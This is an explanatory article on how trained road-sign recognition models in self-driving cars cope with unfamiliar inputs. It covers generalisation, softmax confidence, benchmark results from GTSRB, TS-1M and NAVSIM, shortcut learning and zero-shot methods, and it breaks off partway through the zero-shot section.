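# How trained models handle unfamiliar inputs, with road signs and self-driving cars as the example

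## What does a trained model do with an input it has never seen?

Traffic-sign recognition lets a vehicle find road signs in camera images and work out what they mean. Carmakers first sold it in 2008, to read speed limits, and self-driving cars now use it for a much wider range of signs. It relies on a trained model, a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers fit to example images before the car goes into service. Those numbers normally stay fixed on the road, but almost every image the camera takes is new. Whether the model's output is right depends on how the new image relates to the example images.

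The common textbook example is a stop sign. *AI inference vs. training*, an explainer from the internet company Cloudflare, describes a self-driving car that recognises a stop sign on a road it has never driven on before. "A sign the car has never seen" can describe two very different tasks. In Cloudflare's example, the developers have already shown the model thousands or millions of stop signs, so only this particular sign is new, and the correct label is among those the model can give. In the other task, the car meets a type of warning sign that was not in its training data. The model then has no examples to go on and, in the most common design, no correct label to give. A high score on stop signs at new junctions therefore doesn't show how well the model will handle new types of sign.

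### Training, weights and inference

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for any input. Each weight multiplies another number. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, inputs of 2, −1 and 3 with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 produce a weighted sum of −2.0. Modern sign readers use neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between them. ResNet-50, a common image network, has more than 20 million weights.

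Developers train a sign-reading model on labelled examples, such as a photograph of a stop sign with the label "stop". The model computes an output from each photograph, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the label. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats over the whole collection, often many times. Developers then install the final weights in the car, without the photographs.

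Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output. The model takes an image's pixel values, multiplies them by its weights layer by layer, and produces an answer. This is the same arithmetic as in training, without the step that corrects the weights. Because the weights don't change, the model would compute the same scores if it received the same pixels again, even if those scores were wrong.

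Generalisation means giving correct outputs on inputs that were not in the training data. By this definition, a self-driving car must generalise on almost every camera frame, because frames hardly ever repeat exactly. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million values with 256 possible levels each, which allows for about 10^7,200,000 different images. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that even enormous training collections are tiny compared with the number of possible images. The opposite of generalisation is overfitting, in which a model matches its training images so closely that it fails on others. For example, a model that relied on the particular trees behind each stop sign would do well on its training photographs and badly at other junctions. Developers check for overfitting by keeping some labelled images out of training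 and scoring the model on those alone.

A model can generalise because new images of a stop sign resemble those it was trained on. A textbook chapter from Manning describes this as interpolation between training samples. The new photograph falls among thousands of others with a similar outline, colour and lettering, and weights that give the right answer for those tend to give it for the new one too. This reasoning depends on the new image coming from the same sort of source as the old ones. In statistical terms, the images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Google's glossary compares this assumption to the ideal gas of physics, because it is useful in calculation but almost never exactly true. A difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on is called a distribution shift.

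### From camera image to driving decision

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) describe a complete sign reader that runs on a $399 dashboard computer. They trained it on 41 classes of sign from Indian roads at night. Its parts are typical, and such a system would process a stop sign as follows.

A detector scans the whole frame, resized to 640 by 640 pixels, and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, but does not identify which sign it is. The system ignores boxes with a detector confidence below 0.5 and boxes smaller than 15 pixels on a side, where the sign is too far away to read.

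Next the system cuts the sign out of the frame. It adds a 20% margin on every side of the box, so a box 50 pixels wide yields a crop 70 pixels wide. The margin keeps the sign's rim in the crop when the detector has placed the box slightly off. The system then resizes the crop to a standard 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its colour values to match the images the network was first trained on.

A second network, here ResNet-50, turns the crop into features. Its early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and its later layers respond to larger patterns such as an octagonal outline or white letters on red. These features come from the network's weights rather than from rules written by a programmer. The network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Images of similar things have embeddings that are close together.

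From the embedding, a final set of weights computes one score for each class. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* gives the count for a toy model with four input features and three classes: 12 weights, one for each pairing of feature and class, plus 3 constants. The scores, or logits, can be of any size and either sign, so they are hard to read by themselves. The softmax function converts them into shares of one. In the form in which Stanford University teaches it, the share of class *i* among *C* classes with scores *z* is

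$$S(\mathbf{z})_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that a model with only three classes gives the crop a score of 6.0 for "stop", 2.0 for "give way" and 1.0 for "no entry":

| Class | Score *z* | *e* to the power *z* | Share of the total (413.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6.0 | 403.43 | 97.6% |
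| Give way | 2.0 | 7.39 | 1.8% |
| No entry | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.7% |

The model outputs the class with the largest share, "stop". (The column adds up to 100.1% because of rounding.)

The formula does not justify reading 97.6% as the chance that the sign really is a stop sign. It gives large scores a disproportionate share. In the examples in *What Is the Softmax Function?* (2021), scores of −1, 0 and 1 give the top class 66.5%, and raising its score from 1 to 10 lifts it to 99.99%. Only the gaps between scores count, so scores of 1, −3 and −4 would also give "stop" 97.6%, although each is five points lower than in the table. The shares always add up to 100% over the classes on the list, whatever the picture shows. Mishra and colleagues' system labelled a large decorative blue board by the roadside a direction sign, with 89% confidence.

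A closed-set classifier must choose one label from a list fixed at training. According to the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), early deep-learning sign readers mainly worked by detecting a sign and then labeling it with a closed-set classifier.

A moving car can use more than one frame to classify a sign. Mishra and colleagues run the detector and the classifier on every third frame, track each sign in between, and keep its last five labels. When one label has appeared at least three times with a mean confidence above 0.6, the system locks it. Another label can replace it only if it also appears at least three times and its mean confidence is more than 0.05 higher. On video of dense night traffic, this raised the share of signs with the correct label from 64.75% to 75.33%. This kind of voting removes brief errors, but it doesn't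 correct an error that recurs in frame after frame, which an unfamiliar sign can easily cause.

After the model labels a sign "stop", the car's software must still decide whether to brake, because the sign may face a side road or be half hidden behind a van. The system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore also classifies each sign by whether it is blocked, readable and relevant, so that later software can filter out unsuitable signs. Zhao and colleagues' survey lists matching signs to lanes, stretches of road and rules among the remaining research tasks. Once the car has identified a readable, relevant stop sign, the planning software combines it with the map, the other traffic and the car's own position to compute a path that ends at the stop line.

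Companies divide up this work differently. Rodriguez Hervas explains in *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs* that the chipmaker NVIDIA uses one network to detect signs and another, SignNet, to classify them. NVIDIA's *dwx sign classification sample* comes with separate models for the United States, the European Union and Japan. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, also started with many specialised models but has since moved to a few large ones. In the design described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component merges camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data into objects and embeddings. A language-capable component interprets rare scenes, a decoder turns the results of both into a proposed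 path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. Some competitors instead train a single "end-to-end" system that turns pixels into steering commands. Such a system does not have to produce the label "stop", which makes its sign reading hard to test separately. During inference, all of these designs compute their output from the current input with weights that training has already set.

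### Five kinds of novelty

How new an input is to a model is better judged by the training data than by how strange the input looks to a person. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an image *x* with correct label *y* where the training data give that pair a probability of about zero, *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0. They point out that an earlier scheme listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. By this definition, fog is new to a model trained on clear days but stops being new once foggy images are added to the training set.

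Five kinds of novelty are worth keeping apart for road signs, because a model can cope well with one and fail at another.

In a *new view of a known sign*, the training data covered the type of sign and the sort of light and weather, and only the individual sign, its background and the camera's distance and angle are new. Cloudflare's stop sign on the unfamiliar road is an example, and a temporary stop sign at roadworks usually is too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the temporary sign as an example of something new that the onboard computer has to handle in real time. That sign is new to the car's map, but the classifier's training data usually covers stop signs like it.

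*Changed conditions* alter how a sign looks but not what it means. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A stop sign in fog or behind a wet lens is another example. Schmidt and colleagues call this a covariate corner case, in which the image as a whole is improbable, *P*(*x*) ≈ 0, but its label is not, *P*(*y*) > 0. A stop sign with an unusual shape, material or lettering also fits here, as long as the old label still applies. The difference between changed conditions and a new view is one of degree. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists both rotation and motion blur as natural shifts, and a slight tilt or a little blur is part of any ordinary drive.

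A *new kind of sign* has a meaning that was missing from the training data. The picture may be clear and well lit, but the label has a probability near zero, *P*(*y*) ≈ 0. A model trained only on German signs could encounter one at its first foreign junction. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled images of 454 categories of sign from around the world, whereas GTSRB, a German collection that researchers have long used as a standard test, has 43. A classifier trained on GTSRB alone would have no label for some 400 of the 454.

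A *new combination of known parts* is an arrangement of familiar symbols, numbers or words that was absent from training. An example is a no-entry sign above a plate that exempts bicycles between 7 and 9 on weekdays. The training data may have included many examples of the no-entry disc, the bicycle and the digits, but the rule for the driver depends on how they fit together. Understanding such an arrangement is called compositional generalisation. NVIDIA's SignNet already makes some use of parts. Rodriguez Hervas explains that it detects key features independently, then combines them into sign types, because a single flat list of the world's signs would be too hard to scale.

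An *input made to mislead* differs from the other four because somebody has altered the sign, or the image of it, to change the model's output. For instance, stickers on a stop sign can raise the model's score for "speed limit", though to a human driver they may look like ordinary vandalism. An attacker can try one alteration after another and keep the one that works, whereas fog affects easy and hard images alike.

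Real encounters often mix these. Mishra and colleagues recorded one video at places with two sorts of unfamiliar sign: known types in odd shapes, materials or lettering, and types missing from the 41 classes. Their system correctly labeled 37% of the signs there, compared with 75% in dense city traffic. The detector's score (mean average precision, a standard measure of how well the boxes fit) fell less, from 73% to 59%. So the system still found many of the unfamiliar signs, and most of the loss came in naming them. The 37% combines both sorts of sign, so it doesn't show how the system did on each. The distinction matters in practice because Mishra and colleagues recommend more varied training images for the odd-looking known signs and a way to reject unfamiliar inputs for the missing types.

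### What "without retraining" covers

A model handles an input without retraining when it computes its answer with the weights it already had. Other information supplied with the input can still change that answer. Waymo's cars, for example, take in a detailed map alongside the sensor data, and an updated map can change what a car does at a junction without changing any weights. The five stored labels in Mishra and colleagues' system likewise serve as a short memory outside the weights.

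*SignRAG* (Zhu and Sidhu, 2025) applies the idea to recognition itself. A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, first describes the sign in words. The system then looks up the description in a catalogue of reference designs, and a language model picks the best match from the few candidates returned. Neither model receives any training specific to road signs. To have the system recognise a newly introduced sign, someone can add its design to the catalogue. A borderline case is test-time adaptation, which adjusts some weights or statistics using unlabelled inputs while the model is in use.

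A model can improve between versions through retraining. Waymo describes an "outer learning loop" in which software first flags poor driving in the fleet's records. The company then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the model on them, tests the new version in simulation, and releases it once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Other manufacturers may deliver such a change as a software recall. People who say a self-driving car "learns from experience" usually mean this loop, which changes the model's weights and happens at the company after the event. It can't help the car that is approaching the unfamiliar sign now, and the rest of the fleet will also use the old weights until the new version arrives.

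## How well does recognition carry over to new roads, countries and weather?

A road-sign model usually does well on new photographs from the roads that supplied its training images. Researchers can use a short calculation to work out how far to trust its test score on those roads. The calculation doesn't apply when the car crosses a border or drives into fog, so researchers have to test the model on images from the new conditions. Results published in 2026 differ widely across models and places.

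### New images from the same source

A model's training error is the share of its training images that it labels wrongly. Its expected error is the probability that it will mislabel a new image drawn at random from the same source. For a model *h*, training images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with correct labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and a source distribution *D*, these are

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y]$$

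where the bold 1 counts one for a wrong label and zero for a right one. Developers can compute the training error exactly, but because of overfitting it is usually too low to serve as an estimate of the expected error. Nobody can compute the expected error directly, since that would take every image the source could ever produce.

A held-out test gives an estimate of it. The test images had no influence on the weights, so each one behaves like a toss of the same biased coin, which comes up "wrong" with probability *ε*(*h*). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the average of *m* independent tosses is likely to stray from that probability:

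$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h)-\varepsilon(h)|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

The German benchmark GTSRB, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe in *Man vs. Computer*, has 12,630 test images. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 12{,}630}}\approx 0.012$$

With 95% confidence, the true accuracy is within about 1.2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This margin does not depend on the number of possible images, which is why a test on a few thousand photographs can be informative.

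The margin of 1.2 points holds for a single model chosen before the test. If a team tries 100 models on the same test images and reports the best, the margin that covers all 100 is 1.8 points. The images must also be independent, and those in GTSRB are not, because Stallkamp and colleagues kept 30 frames of each physical sign as the car approached it. The test set therefore shows only about 421 different signs, and the frames of one sign show the same dirt and surroundings, usually in the same light. If each sign's average counts as one observation, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of only 6.6 points. This margin is cautious because the inequality also covers models that are wrong half the time. For a model that is right on 99% of independent images, the true margin is much smaller than 1.2 points.

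The calculation also assumes that new images come from the same source as the test images. A larger test set narrows the margin of error, but the margin still doesn't account for a change of country or season.

Several methods lower the expected error. One is convolution, used in most image networks, in which a layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. In the network that won the GTSRB competition, each grid in the first layer covers 7 by 7 pixels, which takes 147 weights on a colour image, and the layer applies it at 1,764 positions. An edge in the top left of the picture therefore produces the same response as an identical edge in the bottom right, and the training images don't have to show a stop sign in every position. Pooling layers then keep only the strongest response in each block of four neighbouring positions, so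 a shift of about a pixel changes little.

Convolution doesn't help in the same way with changes in rotation, size or brightness. Developers handle those through augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images with the same labels. One GTSRB team, Sermanet and LeCun, made its training set five times larger with small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The winning team applied a new distortion to each image every time the image passed through the network. Augmentation only helps with changes the developers have thought of, and they have to know which changes keep a sign's meaning. For example, a mirror image of a "no left turn" sign prohibits a right turn.

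Photographs from more roads, cameras and seasons work in a similar way, but they can also include changes that nobody thought to simulate.

### The German benchmark of 2011–2012

GTSRB shows how well such methods worked more than a decade ago when training and test images came from the same source. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They then dropped every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine remaining signs, which left 51,840 images in 43 classes. They kept all images of each physical sign together in either the training set or the test set, so no model could score by recognising an individual sign from the training set.

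A committee of convolutional networks from the Swiss institute IDSIA labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly. Linear discriminant analysis, which is much simpler and needs much less computation, reached 95.68%. Thirty-two people each classified 400 test images by clicking one of 43 buttons, and averaged 98.84%. Stallkamp and colleagues gave eight people a trial set of 500 images and asked the best of them to classify the whole test set. That person scored 99.22%.

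The committee made about 68 errors and the best person about 99. Stallkamp and colleagues tested this difference and got a *p*-value of 0.014, but their test treated the images as independent. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a yellow diamond marking a priority road. The sign was so overexposed in about half its frames that the yellow had mostly vanished. A different sample of a few hundred signs could have changed the gap noticeably.

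The best person and the committee also made different kinds of errors. More than 70% of the person's errors were on speed-limit signs, especially in small images where the digits blurred together. This person made no errors on signs with a distinctive shape, such as the priority diamond, or on images larger than 45 pixels. The committee did better on speed limits (99.47% against 98.32%) but lost some accuracy on very close signs, where motion blur is strongest.

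The benchmark stayed open, and the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which created it, lists a later network at 99.71%. At that level, few errors remain to tell methods apart. The scores are for German signs in daylight, and only common ones, because the selection rules had removed 27 of the 70 classes for lack of examples. People also saw each sign as a single cropped picture, without the context of a real drive. The result therefore doesn't show that computers read signs better than drivers do.

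### What theory says about a move to new conditions

After a distribution shift, a held-out test on the old images no longer limits the error on the new ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a weaker guarantee in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers models that choose between two classes, such as "stop sign" and "anything else". Call the distribution that supplied the training data the source, *S*, and the new one the target, *T*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every model *h* in a set of models *H* satisfies

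$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S,U_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

The left-hand side is the error in the new conditions, for example on Polish roads. The term *ε*_S(*h*) is the error on the source, say German roads, and an ordinary held-out test can estimate it.

The divergence, *d̂*, measures how different the two sets of images are for the models being considered. *H* contains every function that the network could compute with some setting of its weights. For any two of those functions, we can compare how often they disagree on the German images with how often they disagree on the Polish ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. Computing it requires images from both countries (*U*_S and *U*_T) but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related quantity in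 practice by training a classifier to tell which country an image comes from. The less accurate the best such classifier is, the smaller the divergence.

The square-root term is there because the divergence is estimated from a limited sample of *m*′ unlabelled images from each country. The number *d*, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set *H* is. The square-root term gets smaller with more images and larger with more flexible models.

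The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single function in *H* can achieve. It is large when the same picture needs different labels in the two places. A round, red-rimmed sign with only the number 50 on it means 50 miles per hour in Britain and 50 kilometres per hour in France, so no function of the picture alone can give the right limit in both countries. Unlabelled images don't show such a conflict, so finding it requires someone who knows what the signs mean in the new country.

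The formula's numerical value is of little use for modern networks. Even with a *d* of 1,000 and a million images from each country, the square-root term is 0.68, or 68 percentage points of error, and a network with millions of weights is far more flexible than a *d* of 1,000 implies. The formula also gives only an upper limit. The actual loss depends on which features the model learned to use. If Polish signs stand in front of different trees, for example, the divergence may be large, but a model that uses only the face of the sign would lose no accuracy.

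### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images that resemble the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them. They demonstrate it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Both predicted the correct label equally well in the training data. A convolutional network cannot learn this shortcut, because it applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

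Shortcuts also occur with real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. They also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

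A sign reader could go wrong in the same ways. If most training images of a deer warning show a forest behind it, green at the edge of the crop helps to predict the label. Cropping the image tightly around the sign removes most of that cue, and the winning GTSRB team did so. Cropping doesn't remove traces of the camera, such as a colour tint or a typical sharpness. If one country's camera took nearly all the images of some sign type, those traces would predict the type just as the token predicted the hospital. Randomly splitting the images into training and test sets leaves the cue in both, so relying on it would raise the test score.

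Suhail and Sethi (2025) measure this kind of reliance in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. They add an artificial cue to the training images, then test the model on images with and without the cue. The difference in accuracy shows how much the model depended on it. They compare several network designs this way because designs that process spatial structure differently are not equally prone to shortcuts. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) examined heat maps of the image regions behind each decision and found that having few training images can also lead a model to rely on shortcuts for the rare classes.

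Collecting more data of the same sort does not reliably solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that large collections still contain systematic biases. A better check is to test the model on images from a source it never trained on.

### TS-1M: testing on regions left out of training

Zhao and colleagues built TS-1M, a collection of road sign images from around the world, sorted into 454 categories. It combines published national collections with other public images, for a total of about 975,000 images before augmentation and 1,267,558 after. Reviewers matched the labels by hand. They merged signs with the same meaning but kept different speed limits, directions and vehicle types separate.

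The transfer test has ten targets, each an existing sign collection. Nine each come from a single country, and the tenth, MTSD, covers many. To test transfer to Poland, for example, Zhao and colleagues removed the Polish collection from the training data, along with any images from the same region in the other collections. They then trained 19 models on the remaining data and tested them on the Polish test images. They did the same for every other target, except that for MTSD they could remove only the collection itself, so that test measures a change of data source more than a change of region.

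The table gives top-1 accuracy for three of them. ResNet50 is the common image network described earlier, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, turns the image and the names of all 454 categories into embeddings and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. Zhao and colleagues took versions of all three models that others had trained on general images and trained them further on road signs. Without this further training, CLIP's accuracy on the 454 categories was below 10%.

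| Region left out of training | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (GTSRB) | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Belgium | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Russia | 93.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| China | 92.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Iran | 91.4% | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| United States | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Turkey | 90.2% | 93.0% | 97.7% |
| Slovenia | 85.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Poland | 84.6% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
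| Many countries (MTSD) | 85.0% | 87.1% | 90.6% |
| Average, weighted by number of test images | 89.0% | 91.4% | 93.5% |

Sign recognition mostly carries over to another country if the training data cover many others, but results for individual countries and models can differ widely from the average. On Polish signs, ResNet50 was wrong 15.4% of the time and CLIP 2.8%, while on German signs ResNet50 was slightly ahead. A developer who compared the two models only on German signs would not have seen the gap on Polish ones.

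CLIP's lead may come from the internet images on which OpenAI originally trained the model's image encoder, which could have included Polish and Turkish road signs. LLaVA, which uses an image encoder from CLIP, scored 95.7% on Polish signs, and every model apart from CLIP and LLaVA scored below 89%. The same two models led on Turkish signs. Training on language doesn't appear to explain CLIP's lead, because BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA averaged between 90.0% and 90.4%, behind ConvNeXt, which has no language component. Zhao and colleagues kept the target regions out of their own training runs but had no control over OpenAI's earlier training. They caution that differences in architecture, earlier training data and adaptation all affect the comparison.

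In the German row, the best of the 19 models reached 95.0% on GTSRB without German training images. The 2011 committee reached 99.46% with them, so the newer model's error rate was about nine times as high. Part of the difference may be because the newer models had to choose from 454 categories and the committee from 43.

#### Rare signs and small images

Two further tests use models trained on all regions. The first covers categories with fewer than 40 test images. TS-1M splits every category between training and testing in the same ratio, so these categories also have fewer than about 180 training images each. The second covers images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, such as those of distant signs.

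| Test images | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| Rare categories | 83.8% | 87.8% | 92.9% |
| Smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 87.7% | 90.9% | 93.1% |

ResNet50's error rate more than doubled on rare signs, from 7.4% to 16.2%. Overall accuracy hardly reflects this, because common signs make up most of the test images. Every model did worse on small images than on the full test set. No method can recover a digit that the camera didn't resolve, but a car will soon have a larger image of the sign as it approaches.

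#### Limits of the TS-1M results

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on pictures already cropped to the sign. On the road, a detector has to find the sign first, and an unfamiliar background or mounting could cause it to miss one. The targets also use the same 454 categories as the training data, so the test measures how well models recognise foreign versions of known sign types. Many of those versions look alike because dozens of countries follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals.

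The figures don't measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new country, either. ResNet50 scored 92.6% on the ordinary test and averaged 89.0% on the ten targets, but the two scores come from different images, and some collections are easier than others. CLIP scored higher on the excluded Polish and Turkish signs than on the ordinary test. To measure the loss, Zhao and colleagues would have to compare a model trained with Polish signs and one trained without them on the same Polish images.

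There is even less evidence on weather. TS-1M includes photographs taken in rain, in fog and at night, but Zhao and colleagues do not report accuracy for each condition. Their small-image test selects images only by size, so it includes clear pictures of distant signs and leaves out large, foggy ones. GTSRB contains only daytime images, and its overexposed priority sign shows that strong light can cause a model with near-perfect average accuracy to fail. Neither collection shows how much accuracy a model trained in clear weather loses in fog. A fair test would use photographs of the same signs in both conditions.

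### Whole driving systems in new places

A complete driving system that moves to a new city has to handle different road layouts, traffic and local habits as well as read signs. A company's launch there is weak evidence of how well a fixed model copes with these changes, because an operator such as Waymo can map the streets, collect local recordings and retrain before it carries passengers. A good safety record afterwards supports the whole process, including the retraining, but doesn't show how the old weights would have performed on the first day. To show that, a company would have to publish results from drives in the new city with weights it had fixed before collecting any data there.

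Academic researchers have made more direct comparisons using recorded drives. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examines NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for end-to-end driving models. Its scenes come from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A model receives the sensor data for one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulation then scores the plan from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, and a plan that leaves the road scores zero. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, so a model could do well partly by remembering the place.

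They divided the same cities into separate training and test districts, which cut the overlap between training and test locations to 0.2%. They then trained each model twice, once on the original division and once on the new one, and compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original version had often trained on other drives past the same spot, while the new version had not.

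| Model | Input | Original training | Separate districts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | No cameras or lidar | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much is due to other differences between the two training sets. The other results suggest that the models had memorised places from training. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Most of the loss came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, often because the planned path left the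 road. The original versions of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also drew roads that were out of every camera's view almost as accurately as visible ones.

The usual way of comparing benchmark scores would have hidden much of this. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own test set, Latent TransFuser appeared to lose 0.3 points instead of 3.8, and Ego-MLP appeared to improve. TS-1M's comparison of the ordinary test with the excluded regions has the same weakness.

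Three months earlier, in *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), of the German engineering company Bosch, had reached the opposite conclusion, that memorised locations were unlikely to explain the high scores of such models. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes in a later version of NAVSIM rose from 39.0 to 42.7. A similar test with two simulated towns in another benchmark, Bench2Drive, produced almost no change.

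Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with two other models, using the recorded scenes of the original NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh, compared with 3.3 for Ego-MLP. In the remaining cities they each lost less than one point. The two teams used different models and different test scenes. The later NAVSIM adds artificial views from positions beside the recorded route, where an exact memory of the route may be less useful, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether their finding extends to those views. Their evidence is stronger for recorded scenes, because they compared models on identical scenes and found the loss where it would be expected if the models relied on memory. They also tested DrivoR, but trained it only once on each division of the data.

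The main experiment by Löwens and colleagues limits what we can conclude about driving from either result. They replaced DrivoR's view of the current scene with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot. The model then had no information about where other cars were or whether a light was red, yet it scored 91.1 on the original NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with its cameras. Plans that last only four seconds and start from the car's real speed and acceleration evidently require little reaction to traffic. On Bench2Drive's longer simulated routes, the same change cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. The losses that Poh and colleagues measured therefore mainly concern road layout and are only weak evidence about whether a model can cope with unfamiliar traffic or signs. The separate-districts test used new streets in cities that were still in the training data. Only the Pittsburgh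 experiments removed a whole city, and their training data still included many American roads from Boston and Las Vegas.

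## Can a model name a kind of sign that was absent from its training?

In the TS-1M transfer tests, the signs came from regions left out of training, but each belonged to one of the 454 categories in the training data. A car may also encounter a type of sign that is not in any of the training categories. An ordinary classifier cannot name such a sign, however clear the picture. A model that compares pictures with words sometimes can, because a developer can add a category by typing its name. Its success depends on the model, the wording, and apparently how often similar signs appeared in the web data used to train it.

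### Why a closed-set classifier cannot

The last layer of a closed-set classifier has a separate group of weights for each class on its list. ResNet-50 produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so a version for the 43 GTSRB classes needs 2,048 weights and one added constant for each class, or 88,107 numbers. Training sets these numbers from labelled examples. If nobody collected examples of a class, it has no weights in this layer, and the network computes no score for it.

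Nothing in the output reveals this, because the softmax shares of the listed classes still add up to 100%. Suppose that the three-class model from the earlier example meets a weight-limit sign, a white disc with a red rim and "7.5t" in the middle:

| Class | Score *z* | *e* to the power *z* | Share of the total (10.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 2.1 | 8.17 | 80.2% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 1.35 | 13.3% |
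| Give way | −0.4 | 0.67 | 6.6% |

The model outputs "no entry" with about 80% confidence, and a car that obeyed the label would avoid a road it may legally use.

A model could give each of the three classes 33.3% when shown an unfamiliar sign, which would look uncertain, but training doesn't push it to do so. The loss function only compares outputs with labels on the training images, all of which belong to a listed class, so the scores for any other picture are a by-product of fitting those images. Developers can add a class called "other", but the model learns it only from the odd signs they collected. Software that rejects unfamiliar inputs could keep the wrong label from reaching the planner, but it would not supply the right one.

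The embedding may still contain useful information about the new sign, such as its round outline, red rim and digits. The two main methods for naming new categories keep such features and replace the fixed list of outputs with a list that people can extend using words.

### Describing a sign by its properties

Christoph Lampert, Hannes Nickisch and Stefan Harmeling made attribute-based zero-shot learning widely known in 2009, using photographs of animals. To use it, developers train a model to recognise properties such as shape and colour. Someone then describes each new class by listing its properties, and the model picks the class whose description best fits the picture.

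Let $a_k^c$ be 1 if class *c* has property *k* and 0 if it does not. In a simple version, the score of class *c* for image *x* is the product of the probabilities that each of the *K* properties is as described:

$$\text{score}(c \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k=a_k^c \mid x)$$

A model might be trained on images of deer and cattle warnings but none of moose warnings. Given an image of a moose warning, it might estimate a 95% chance that the sign is a triangle, 90% that it has a red rim, 80% that it shows an animal and 5% that it shows digits. For a property that a class should not have, the formula uses 100% minus the estimate, so the absence of digits counts as 95%.

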